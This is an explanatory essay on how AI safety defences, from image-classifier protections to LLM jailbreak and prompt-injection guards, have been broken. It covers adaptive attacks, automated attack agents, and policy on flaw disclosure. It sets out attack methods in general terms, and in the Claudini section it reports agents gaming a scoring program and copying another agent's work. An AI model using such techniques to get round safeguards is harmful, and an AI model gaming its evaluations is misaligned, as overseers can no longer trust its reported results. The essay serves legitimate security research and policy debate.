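By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, so researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his supervisor, David Wagner, tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose such methods. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was there. When Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for each detector, all ten failed. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

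One of the detectors caught 98% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker took the detector into account, every attack succeeded with only about 10% more alteration to the digits.

Anish Athalye joined Carlini and Wagner to write *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, published in February 2018. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted 13 papers on defences that year. Nine claimed to resist attackers with white-box access but offered no mathematical proof. The three researchers broke six of the nine completely and a seventh in part. They could not refute the other two, which both used adversarial training, meaning that the classifier was trained on adversarial examples.

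Almost no researchers tested their defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. That year Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two others chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences and spent two months attacking them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes how they substantially weakened all thirteen and reduced most to the level of an unprotected classifier. They reported on every defence they had originally picked, so they did not get this result by leaving out the ones that held. Before publishing, they contacted the researchers behind each defence. All but one group replied, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

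Carlini had expected to find progress. In a blog post that month, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), he wrote that ten of the thirteen papers had at least tried an adaptive attack, but that the defences had failed in the same way as those of 2018.

### How a defence can hide a weakness

An attacker with white-box access to a classifier doesn't have to guess which pixels to change. Let L(x) be the classifier's loss on an image x, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. The gradient ∇L(x) gives the direction in which a tiny change to the image would raise the loss fastest. The attack takes a small step in that direction, recalculates and repeats:

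x_next = x + α · ∇L(x)

Here α is the size of the step, and the attacker keeps the total change within whatever limit the threat model sets.

This works only if the gradient is informative. Suppose a defence begins by rounding the brightness of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth. Pixels at 0.66 and 0.67 both become 0.7. Tiny changes now usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack cannot start. But a change from 0.66 to 0.76 still reaches the classifier, as 0.8, and the classifier is as easy to fool as before. An attacker can recover a useful gradient by estimating it with a smooth approximation of the rounding.

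Seven of the nine ICLR defences obfuscated the gradient, the three finders' term for hiding it. Some included steps like rounding, some added randomness, and some used such long chains of calculation that the gradient shrank to nothing or became uselessly large. One of them, thermometer encoding, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to give 80% accuracy under attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that a better attack reduced this to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had made the classifier easier to attack because the adversarial training used an attack that the encoding itself had weakened.

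Researchers can spot this without breaking the defence. White-box attacks should succeed at least as often as black-box ones. Larger changes should succeed more often than smaller ones, and unlimited changes should always succeed, because the attacker could then swap in a different picture. If a defence's published results violate these rules, the attack was probably flawed. The problem also occurs outside images, as Łucki and colleagues found with the noise in the unlearning method RMU.

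Adversarial training remains the main exception among image defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it still holds up in tests, but it is hard to apply to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### How few people do this work

In Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*, a podcast interview from early 2025, Carlini estimated that papers he had co-written had probably broken more image-classifier defences than all other papers combined. Carlini, Rando and colleagues' *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) provides a rough check on his estimate. It cites five papers as evidence that more than thirty published defences were ineffective, and Carlini was an author of four, although he also helped choose the list. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*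 (2024), a work from outside his circle, mentions his group's reputation for "brief rebuttals".

Carlini says he breaks so many defences because he enjoys it and tends to get there before anyone else. The way researchers earn credit probably also favours people who can break a defence in an afternoon. As Carlini and colleagues point out, academics don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to cover eight, ten or thirteen at a time.

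In September 2020, Carlini recorded his screen while he attacked a defence that a major security conference was about to publish, and posted the result as *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*. He opened the defence's code for the first time at the start of the recording. After 72 minutes, he had reduced the detector's AUROC to 0.40, which is worse than chance. After less than two and a half hours it was 0.017, which means that the detector nearly always rated his attack images as less suspicious than ordinary ones. He called such work "often a purely mechanical process" and said that people greatly overestimate its difficulty.

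Breaking defences may be mechanical only for someone who has done it many times. The podcast's host described Carlini as attributing part of his success to an intuition he couldn't put into words. But four undergraduates with no experience of adversarial attacks broke several defences with Carlini as their adviser, for a paper that appeared at ICLR in 2022. He wrote none of the code for their experiments. This suggests that beginners can do much of the work if an expert tells them where to look, and that experts are in short supply. In early 2020, each of the three main machine-learning conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 papers on defences, and Carlini concluded that some were accepted only because no qualified reviewer had read them.

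### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, the specialists who had broken defences for image models also broke defences for language models. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences of four types, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others meant to stop hidden instructions.

| How the defence works | Defences, with the highest attack success rate reported |
|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting (over 95%), Prompt Sandwiching (over 95%), RPO (98%) |
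| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit breakers (100%), StruQ (100%), MetaSecAlign (96%) |
| Screens text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor (over 90% each), PIGuard (71%) |
| Checks for tampering with the help of a secret | Data Sentinel (every case), MELON (95%) |

MetaSecAlign's developers, like most of the others, had reported an attack success rate near zero. They had measured 2% on a standard set of static attacks, but the new attack reached 96% in the same setting.

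The team used four families of attack, all of which already existed:

- Gradient-based attacks follow the same kind of signal as attacks on images. They are unreliable on text, because words come in discrete steps and a small change of wording can have large, unpredictable effects.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes attacks, and training rewards it for those that work.
- In a search, a program keeps the most promising attempts and has a language model produce variations on them.
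- People invent attacks themselves. More than 500 took part in an online contest.

For each defence, the team picked the automated attack that seemed most likely to work. The contestants succeeded in every scenario they faced. They made 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On a subset of scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants succeeded 100% of the time.

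A scenario counted as a human success if any contestant succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical person is better than the program. But a defence on a public product also faces many attackers. The result is the reverse of what happened with images, where simple programs broke defences far more effectively than people could by hand. Specialists known for gradient-based attacks therefore needed help from people skilled at writing prompts.

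Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They also tested different defences on different tasks, so the percentages aren't comparable across defences. The results are strong evidence against the original claims, but a company can't use them to work out which defence would take an attacker the most effort to break. The team considered filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

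### Company researchers who attack other people's work

Nine of the fourteen people on the team worked for companies that build leading AI models: six at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and Carlini at Anthropic. The others were at ETH Zürich, Northeastern University, the AI Sequrity Company and HackAPrompt, which runs prompt-hacking contests. Sander Schulhoff of HackAPrompt was also affiliated with the training programme MATS.

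The company staff were outsiders to most of the twelve defences, and their jobs gave them no special access. The clearest exceptions were Model Armor, for the Google DeepMind staff, and StruQ, for its co-author Chawin Sitawarin. Schulhoff also helped to break a defence of his own, since the paper cites him as its source for Prompt Sandwiching. The employers did provide computing power, salaries and colleagues with the same skills, but the finds made without inside access are not evidence that companies are good at catching their own mistakes.

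An employer can still decide whether a finding becomes public. Carlini joined Google Brain after finishing his doctorate in 2018 and stayed when it became part of Google DeepMind. He left for Anthropic in March 2025, and explained in *Career Update* (2025) that getting approval to publish had become considerably harder. He said he had managed to write his papers only because he was willing to force his way through "regardless of what the rules say". This is one side of a workplace disagreement, and he gave no details. But if someone with his reputation had trouble, less established colleagues may have abandoned papers that nobody outside the company has heard of. He expected Anthropic to be more open, but admitted he had received assurances that others might not get.

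Carlini also considered a university post and a new security nonprofit. He had worked out much of the plan for the nonprofit, and several funders were interested, so a lack of money did not keep him from working independently. He chose a company because he wanted to influence leading models before their release, preferred technical work to advising, and could easily leave.

Tramèr earned his doctorate at Stanford and, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Florian Tramer*, spent a year at Google Brain. He now leads a laboratory at ETH Zürich. Schmidt Sciences' page *Florian Tramèr* lists him under its programme on the science of trustworthy AI, so philanthropy supports at least some of this work. He and Carlini have kept collaborating across employers. Carlini was on all four teams that attacked the three batches of image defences and the twelve language-model defences. Together,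 these teams tested 44 defences and broke or weakened 42. Tramèr and Wagner were on two teams each.

Specialists mainly carry over a way of looking for weaknesses from one safety technique to the next. On the podcast, Carlini said he goes through a long mental list of past breaks until he finds the pattern that a new defence fits. He tries to identify the one component that matters in a complicated system. He also starts with the simplest possible measure of success, so that he can see why an attack fails. These habits helped when he advised students who attacked models designed to resist retraining, the kind of safeguard that TAR was supposed to provide. The attack techniques themselves carried over less well, and the students had to do a lot of new work.

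### GPT-4 as a programmer

If breaking a defence is often mechanical, a machine might be able to do it. Carlini tested this on AI-Guardian, a defence for image classifiers that a leading security conference had just published. It relied on a secret alteration to each image, and its developers claimed 98% robustness. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes how Carlini told GPT-4 what to do in ordinary English and had it write the code, apart from small corrections. The attack recovered the secret alteration by querying the system, and robustness fell to 8%. AI-Guardian's developers accepted the result.

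Carlini, not GPT-4, noticed that something was wrong with the paper's results, after Tramèr pointed the paper out to him. According to the paper, attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time even when the attacker replaced the central 90% of the image. For that to be true, the classifier would have had to recognise objects from the edges alone.

Carlini also supplied all the ideas for the attack, and GPT-4 turned them into working code, including several bad ones that it did not flag. It wrote routine code quickly and almost without error, but it kept repeating mistakes he had already corrected. He was sure he would have been faster on his own.

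### Agents that attack without supervision

*AutoAdvExBench*, published in March 2025, tested whether models could do the whole job. Carlini and colleagues, including Tramèr and Nasr, started with more than 600,000 papers and found 51 working implementations of image defences. Most of the others they tried no longer ran. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to analyse. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run programs and act on the results, had to alter images to cut each classifier's accuracy to less than half.

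Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. General-purpose coding agents broke none, so the team had built a special agent that divided the task into four stages, as a human expert would. Of the 51 real defences, the best agent got 31 into a usable form, found a workable gradient for 22 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

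Messy code caused much of the agent's trouble, and so did misleading gradients, a problem that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had explained in 2018. The agent never worked out how to correct these gradients. Attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so even a low success rate could be useful to someone with many defences to check.

Those models are now old, and agents have become much better at handling real code. *ExploitGym* (2026) reports that, with standard protections switched off, an agent running Claude Mythos Preview turned 157 software vulnerabilities into working attacks within a two-hour limit, and one running GPT-5.5 did so for 120. These vulnerabilities were in ordinary software, not AI safety techniques, but exploiting them takes some of the skills that the agents of 2025 lacked.

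### Agents that design new attacks

In *Claudini* (March 2026), a team from MATS, Imperial College London and research institutes in Tübingen asked an AI agent to design better attacks instead of applying known ones. They gave it more than 30 published attack algorithms with their results, a program that scored new algorithms, and a fixed computing budget for each test. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, proposed an algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again, about a hundred times in a typical run. All the attacks were white-box.

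One target was an open-weight classifier from OpenAI that screens text for harmful content. The agent's best algorithm got 80% of 40 dangerous requests past it, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. None of these requests had been used in the design process. Another of the agent's algorithms succeeded every time against the larger version of MetaSecAlign. The best earlier algorithm reached 82%, and only after the researchers had tuned its settings with standard software.

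Six years earlier, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had stressed that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Claudini* describes its method as an automated form of adaptive attack, but the MetaSecAlign result doesn't quite contradict the older view. The agent had never studied how MetaSecAlign works. It had developed a stronger general-purpose attack on unrelated models by trying to make them produce random strings of text. The attack on OpenAI's classifier comes closer to contradicting that view, because there the agent worked on the target itself. Neither result shows an agent reading about an unfamiliar defence and working out why it must fail, as Carlini did with AI-Guardian.

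The agents got most of their improvement by combining parts of existing algorithms and adjusting the settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to get a stuck search moving again. The agents did much worse without the full library of earlier work. Starting from a single older algorithm raised Claude Opus 4.6's best error score from 0.12 to 2.12 and GPT-5.5's from 1.06 to 6.03, where lower is better. Both agents could search the internet for the missing algorithms, but only Claude found a useful one.

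The team suggests that the set-up may be partly at fault, because each agent had to run a complete attack before it learned anything, whereas a person can test part of an idea. They regard their results as a lower bound on what agents can do. They also argue that a claim of robustness is credible only if the defence has survived attacks of this kind. That is a sensible minimum for open-weight models, but meeting it would prove little, because the human contestants in Nasr's study beat every defence they faced, including those that sometimes held out against automated search.

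People still contributed a good deal. Researchers had invented the 30-odd algorithms over several years, and the *Claudini* team chose the goal, wrote the scoring program and kept back some of the tests. They also had to watch for cheating. Late in one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for example by making its attacks longer than the rules allowed and by trying many random starting points until one scored well. These tricks greatly improved its reported score, but the algorithms did no better on the tests kept back. GPT-5.5 noticed a loophole in the random-text task within eight attempts, and the researchers told the model not to use it. In another run, GPT-5.5 discovered that a Claude agent was working on the same computers and began to copy its solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

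## Counting the finders, and why authors miss flaws in their own techniques

The people who first showed that thirteen well-known safety techniques fail include academics, hobbyists, government testers and staff of a cloud company. None of them had helped build the technique they broke.

| Technique | Claim | First public finder | Access | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's refusals | November 2022 | December 2022, mostly hobbyists | Free chat account | Under a day |
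| CCS, a probe for truth | December 2022 | June 2023, academics | White-box | 6 months |
| Maryland watermark | January 2023 | March 2023, mainly academics | Black-box | 2 months |
| SelfHash watermark | June 2023 | February 2024, academics | Black-box | 8 months |
| Harry Potter unlearning | October 2023 | February 2024, mainly academics | White-box | 4 months |
| RMU unlearning | April 2024 | July 2024, independent researchers | White-box | 3 months |
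| Circuit breakers on Llama 3 | June 2024 | July 2024, independent researchers | White-box | 1 month |
| Cygnet | June 2024 | July 2024, hobbyist | Black-box | 1 month |
| TAR, against retraining | August 2024 | December 2024, academics and company researchers | White-box | 4 months |
| Constitutional Classifiers demonstration | February 2025 | February 2025, member of the public | Black-box | Within a week |
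| Threshold of Apollo's deception probe | February 2025 | June 2026, government testers | White-box | 16 months |
| GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards | April 2026 | April 2026, government testers | Arranged by OpenAI | 6 hours of testing |
| Fable 5's safeguards | June 2026 | June 2026, business partner and rival | Black-box | 2 days |

The Maryland watermark comes closest to being an exception, because one of the two groups that broke it came mostly from the same university. Academics did most of the work of breaking five techniques, and members of the public broke three. Independent researchers and government testers broke two each, and Amazon broke one. Six finders had white-box access, all to models that anyone could download. Only the test of GPT-5.5 depended on special access from the developer.

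All five techniques that guarded a model people could chat with failed within about a month. ChatGPT's refusals lasted less than a day, according to the AI Incident Database's *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022). The other eight techniques lasted a median of four months. Two of the three that lasted longest were probes, which nobody could test from a chat window.

These times are rough. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* appeared a month after the circuit breakers paper, but only a few days after Gray Swan released the code. The times may also overstate how fragile techniques are on average, because techniques that survive have no failure date and people seldom publish failed attacks.

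### Flaws that never become public

Nobody can tell from these cases whether outsiders find more flaws than insiders do. Suppose a technique has 100 flaws. Insiders find 90 and fix them before release without publishing them, and outsiders find and publish the other 10. Anyone who counts only published flaws will miss the 90 that insiders found and conclude that outsiders found every flaw.

More generally, suppose insiders find I flaws and publish a fraction p of them, while outsiders find O flaws and publish them all. The outsiders' share of the public record is then

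O / (O + pI)

In the example, outsiders' share of published flaws is 100% if insiders publish nothing, 53% if they publish one flaw in ten, and 10% if they publish everything. Outsiders don't know what fraction insiders publish (p), so they can't calculate the real share from the published one.

Insiders do find flaws. Willison (2023) relays a description of how OpenAI set one chatbot to attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. OpenAI found all of these attacks internally, and few people outside the company would have heard of them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 is a rare case of a company reporting a jailbreak from its own search.

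Even before ChatGPT came out, insiders had published the trick that later made its users famous. Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 paper on crowdworkers mentioned that Anthropic's staff had got offensive answers from a refusal-trained model by asking it to play a malevolent character. The users deserve credit for breaking ChatGPT, but researchers at a rival company already knew that this kind of attack worked on models trained to refuse.

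Companies choose what goes into a system card, and some evidence suggests they leave a lot out. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued with their model releases with 248 sources published afterwards, 211 of them entirely from third parties. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial. In interviews, developers said such disclosures get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a rule. The study covered matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact, so it isn't direct evidence about jailbreaks. But companies have a stronger reason not to disclose jailbreaks, because publishing one can help an attacker.

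One proposal from the days after ChatGPT's launch would let outsiders check whether a company had already found an attack itself. Before a release, the company would publish a hash of its description of each attack it knew about. A hash is a short code computed from a text that doesn't reveal the text. Once outsiders found the same attack, the company would release the description, and anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that the company had known.

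Selective publication can explain why insiders are missing from the table, but not why the authors' claims were wrong. Microsoft's researchers missed much of the Harry Potter knowledge that remained in their model, even if they fixed other flaws before releasing it.

### What browser makers' records show

The data on web browsers is better because their developers log security flaws no matter who reports them. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers the reports for Firefox from 2012 to 2022 and for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, from 2008 to 2022. It uses email addresses, tags and comments to separate internal reports from external ones.

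| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reports | 13,137 | 4,229 |
| External reports | 12,221 | 1,837 |
| External share | 48% | 30% |
| Internal reports that concern stable releases | 50.1% | Under half |
| External reports that concern stable releases | 78.9% | 57.8% |

Outsiders found about half the reported flaws in one browser and less than a third in the other. If Google and Mozilla had kept their internal reports secret, outsiders would have appeared to find all of them. Insiders made more of their finds in development versions, before the flaws could reach the stable releases that most people use. The worked example assumes that companies behave this way.

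The two groups also reported significantly different mixes of flaws in both browsers, so outsiders did more than add people to the same search. In Chromium, insiders most often reported code that reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that keeps using memory after the program has released it.

This comparison holds best for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have permanent security staff and pay for outside reports as browser makers do. It holds less well for a handful of researchers who announce an unlearning method, because they have no permanent team to catch flaws before release, and outsiders probably find a larger share. Counting flaws also suits browsers better, because a developer can usually patch each browser flaw separately, whereas a single successful attack on a defence may refute the whole claim made for it.

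### Weak tests and too little time

The most direct reason authors missed flaws is that their tests couldn't reveal them. Nasr and colleagues think language-model defences are tested less well than image defences were a decade earlier. Researchers often rely on static attacks, as MetaSecAlign's developers did, or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence. In the Harry Potter case, too, the original prompts didn't reveal what a trivia quiz later did.

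A test can also credit a defence with results that something else produced, as *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) argues about guardrails, the filters around a model. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests by itself and 95 with a filter. The filter's developers could report a 95% refusal rate, but the filter added only five refusals. A stronger attack wouldn't correct this mistake, because the error is in what the researchers compare.

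Weak tests don't explain every missed flaw. TAR's authors attacked their own method at length, and Anthropic paid others to attack a prototype of its classifiers. Where the tests were weak, we still need to explain why competent researchers chose them.

Authors who miss flaws in their own defences may have stopped attacking them too soon. The specialists who attacked thirteen image defences in 2020 spent an average of about five days on each. Authors who have worked on a defence for months could spend a week trying to break it, and Nasr and colleagues recommend making some of those attempts by hand.

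But more time doesn't help if people spend it on the wrong attack. RMU would have withstood its authors' automated search however long they ran it, and Fable 5's testers mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, not narrow ones like Amazon's. Lack of time is a good explanation for the failures of academic image defences, but a poor one for those of well-funded commercial safeguards.

### Attack skill and the number of outsiders

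Authors may miss flaws in their own techniques because they lack the skill to attack them well. The same specialists, such as Carlini and Schwinn, are often among the finders, and many people who design defences have never broken one.

Circuit breakers are the best evidence against this explanation. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson were already accomplished attackers when they proposed the defence, yet they missed flaws that outsiders found within weeks. The first people to jailbreak ChatGPT, by contrast, needed no technical skill.

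Finding a flaw may depend on the kind of experience a person has, and a small team is unlikely to have every useful kind. For *Hackers vs. Testers*, Votipka and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 software testers and outside hackers about how they find flaws and how they learned to. The two groups worked through similar steps but got different results, largely because their experience had taught them different things about security. The study can't show how large this effect is, because it relies on a small number of people's accounts of their own work. But the finding fits circuit breakers well, which came from experts in automated attacks, while the testers who succeeded on half of the harmful requests had learned to gradually overcome a model's refusals in conversation. It also fits CCS, which two philosophers criticised with an argument about what "true" could mean for a probe.

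A large crowd is much more likely to have it, and would have an advantage even without special skills. Suppose each of 50 expert testers has a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw. The probability that at least one of them notices it is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

If each of a million users has only a one in 100,000 chance of finding a flaw, the probability that at least one of them finds it is above 99.99%. This assumes that users search independently, so it overstates the advantage of a crowd whose members copy one another's prompts. But their searches would have to overlap a great deal to remove that advantage.

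The number of potential outside finders is growing fast, at least in ordinary software. *SoK*, a November 2026 survey of AI in vulnerability research (not the survey of jailbreak defences with the same short title), counts 10,326 distinct people and organisations credited with finding software flaws in 2026, up from 3,987 in 2025. First-time finders received 70% of the credits.

The number of people looking for flaws helps explain why ChatGPT's refusals and the Constitutional Classifiers demonstration failed, but it explains almost nothing about the failures of the research techniques. Teams of two or three people found serious flaws in circuit breakers, CCS and the SelfHash watermark, and Amazon didn't need many people to get around Fable 5's safeguards. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, lists greater participation as only one benefit of outside evaluation, along with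 wider coverage, freedom from conflicts of interest, and speed.

The browser records suggest that wider coverage helps. Fewer than 9% of the flaws in Chromium's stable releases had a second, independent finder, although nearly 1,300 outsiders had reported flaws in those releases. This is partly because the developers fixed many flaws before anyone else could find them. But fixes in stable releases took an average of 81 days, which left time for others to find the same flaws. If most searchers find different flaws, an extra searcher is likely to find something new.

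### Anchoring on the design

Authors tend to test a technique against the problem they designed it to solve. Shostack thought he had avoided this kind of anchoring. Eldan and Russinovich trained their model to continue stories without Harry Potter terms, then mainly measured how it continued stories. Zou and colleagues assumed that harmful internal states don't depend on the attack that produced them, so testing long conversations seemed less important.

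Nasr and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that whoever proposes a defence is often in the best position to find its weaknesses. Several members of the RMU team jailbroke their own method, and Sitawarin and Schulhoff helped to break theirs. In each case, though, this happened after the original claim was published.

Both views can be right. Knowing a design helps people attack it but doesn't make them want to. From the outside it's hard to tell whether an author overlooked a test or preferred not to run it, and no one has run an experiment on safety techniques that would distinguish the two. Such an experiment would need two groups of equally skilled testers, only one of which knew the design.

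### Rewards for good results

Authors benefit when their technique works, and researchers in other fields have measured how much this affects results. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, studied computer methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. They looked for pairs of methods that had been compared twice, first by the newer method's authors and later by someone with no stake in either.

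The authors ranked their own method above the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 95%. In the later neutral comparisons, the same new methods won only 64% of the time. The new methods were better on average, but by less than the original papers implied. Both groups compared the same pairs of methods, so the gap can't come from a difference in the methods studied. The study is limited because Buchka and colleagues didn't search the literature systematically, and the person who recorded the results knew which papers were neutral and expected a bias.

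None of this requires dishonesty. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* describes how researchers can end up with the dataset or setting that suits their method, and tune the method to the data they have. Buchka and colleagues add that authors look for a bug when their own method gets a bad result, but accept a bad result for a competitor's. Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect. If five versions are equally good, with a true score of 80% and a typical random error of 3 points, the best of the five will score about 83.5% on average. Authors who report that score will overstate the version's performance by about 3.5 points on average.

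Drug research has the largest body of evidence on financial interests. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies of them. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At the first ratio, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

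Standard checks for bias showed no general difference in method between sponsored and other studies, except that sponsored studies more often did well on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their own results, a mismatch that also appears in the Harry Potter paper. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

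The comparison with drug trials fits companies that sell a protected model better than academics, who mostly stand to gain reputation. It can also mislead about how far a biased evaluation overstates its results. Patients don't try to make a drug fail, so a biased trial overstates an average effect by a limited amount. An attacker looks for the cases the authors left out, which is how the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign could rise from a reported 2% to 96%.

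Outsiders' incentives favour finding flaws. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the works cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy and found 644 distinct papers on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. At security conferences and journals, the ratio was 2.1 to 1. Zhang argues that attacks are easier to publish because an attack has to succeed only once, under conditions the attacker chooses, while reviewers expect a defence to work everywhere. Companies also seldom publish the defences they use, so defenders may be doing better than the public record suggests.

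These figures come from works that surveys chose to cite, and some of the surveys were about a particular kind of attack. The preference also isn't universal, since papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR included slightly more defences than attacks. Still, some security researchers build their careers on finding flaws, almost always in other people's work.

People who have both built and broken defences offer the closest thing to a test of these explanations. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson found flaws in other people's models but missed them in their own defence. Sitawarin co-wrote StruQ and a year later helped to break it, as part of a team that set out to break defences. Their skill and knowledge can't have changed as much as their results did, which suggests that the task people set themselves matters more than their ability. The comparison is imperfect because Sitawarin's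 second team also had stronger attacks and more people than the StruQ team had the year before.

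## Access, legal protection and rules for reporting flaws

People who want to break a safety technique also need a model to test, an account that won't be banned for the attempt, and someone who will act on the result. When a model's weights are private, the company that owns it controls nearly all of this.

### What testers can reach

In March 2024, most independent testing focused on Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's models, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Researchers could run Llama on their own computers, so they did not risk losing an account for asking harmful questions. OpenAI's models were popular with the public and easy to test automatically through a paid interface, and the company often enforced its rules loosely.

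These two kinds of access reveal different flaws. Open weights allowed researchers to run the white-box tests that exposed flaws in RMU and circuit breakers, but an open-weight model may not be one that millions of people use. Through a paid interface, researchers can test the actual product, but they often can't tell why a harmful request failed. The model may have refused, a filter may have caught the request, or the website may have cut the answer short. The company may also change or retire the model during a study, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

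Some companies give selected researchers free credits or deeper access. Longpre and his co-authors complained that applicants often heard nothing back, and that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help. A company that chooses its own testers can also favour people who share its views.

Terms of service add a legal risk. The major developers' terms prohibited jailbreaking for any purpose and let the companies close accounts without giving a reason. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. Meta could withdraw a researcher's right to use Llama 2, even though the model's weights were open.

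Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers responded by choosing milder attacks or by showing their results only to close contacts. This comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with such research, so it can't show how many others gave up. The terms didn't stop the public from jailbreaking ChatGPT, but they probably deter academics more than hobbyists, because an academic publishes under a real name and may need the same account for other work.

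### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and his co-authors asked AI companies for two such promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

The legal risk in the United States comes mainly from two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted material. It isn't clear how either law applies to a jailbreak, but researchers have some reason to worry. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

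Under the proposed legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy. It would also waive any terms of service that prohibited the research. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a role that Meta and Anthropic had under their policies at the time.

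Companies would lose little by making this promise, because it would not protect criminals, who break the rules anyway. But it would cover only civil lawsuits. Generating some kinds of images is a crime whatever the purpose, and only a government can make an exception. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy was not written for jailbreaks.

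The promise about accounts is harder to keep, because a company has to decide whether to trust someone who is still sending dangerous requests. Longpre and his co-authors suggested that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Or a company could suspend accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers. Advance vetting would suit academics but would probably exclude many of the hobbyists who found the first flaws in refusal training. Hobbyists could appeal, but only after losing access.

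OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, but it remained unclear exactly what this covered. More than two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned that such protections might not apply to jailbreaks, because companies' security programmes often explicitly excluded jailbreaks.

### Reports that reach more than one company

Legal protection doesn't help a researcher who has found a flaw but doesn't know whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, proposed a system for reporting flaws. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. They point out that a flaw in one model is often present in others, yet researchers tend to tell one developer or nobody. The automated strings of 2023, for example, worked on three companies'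 chatbots.

The paper proposes a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy the model's behaviour violates. The report should also include how often any harmful answers occur. A model can respond differently each time to the same prompt, so a jailbreak that works 45 times in 50 is more urgent than one that works once.

A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every affected organisation, including companies that build products on someone else's model. It would decide how long sensitive flaws stay secret, handle requests to extend that period and eventually inform the public. The paper also recommends that developers pay for reports of safety flaws as well as conventional security flaws.

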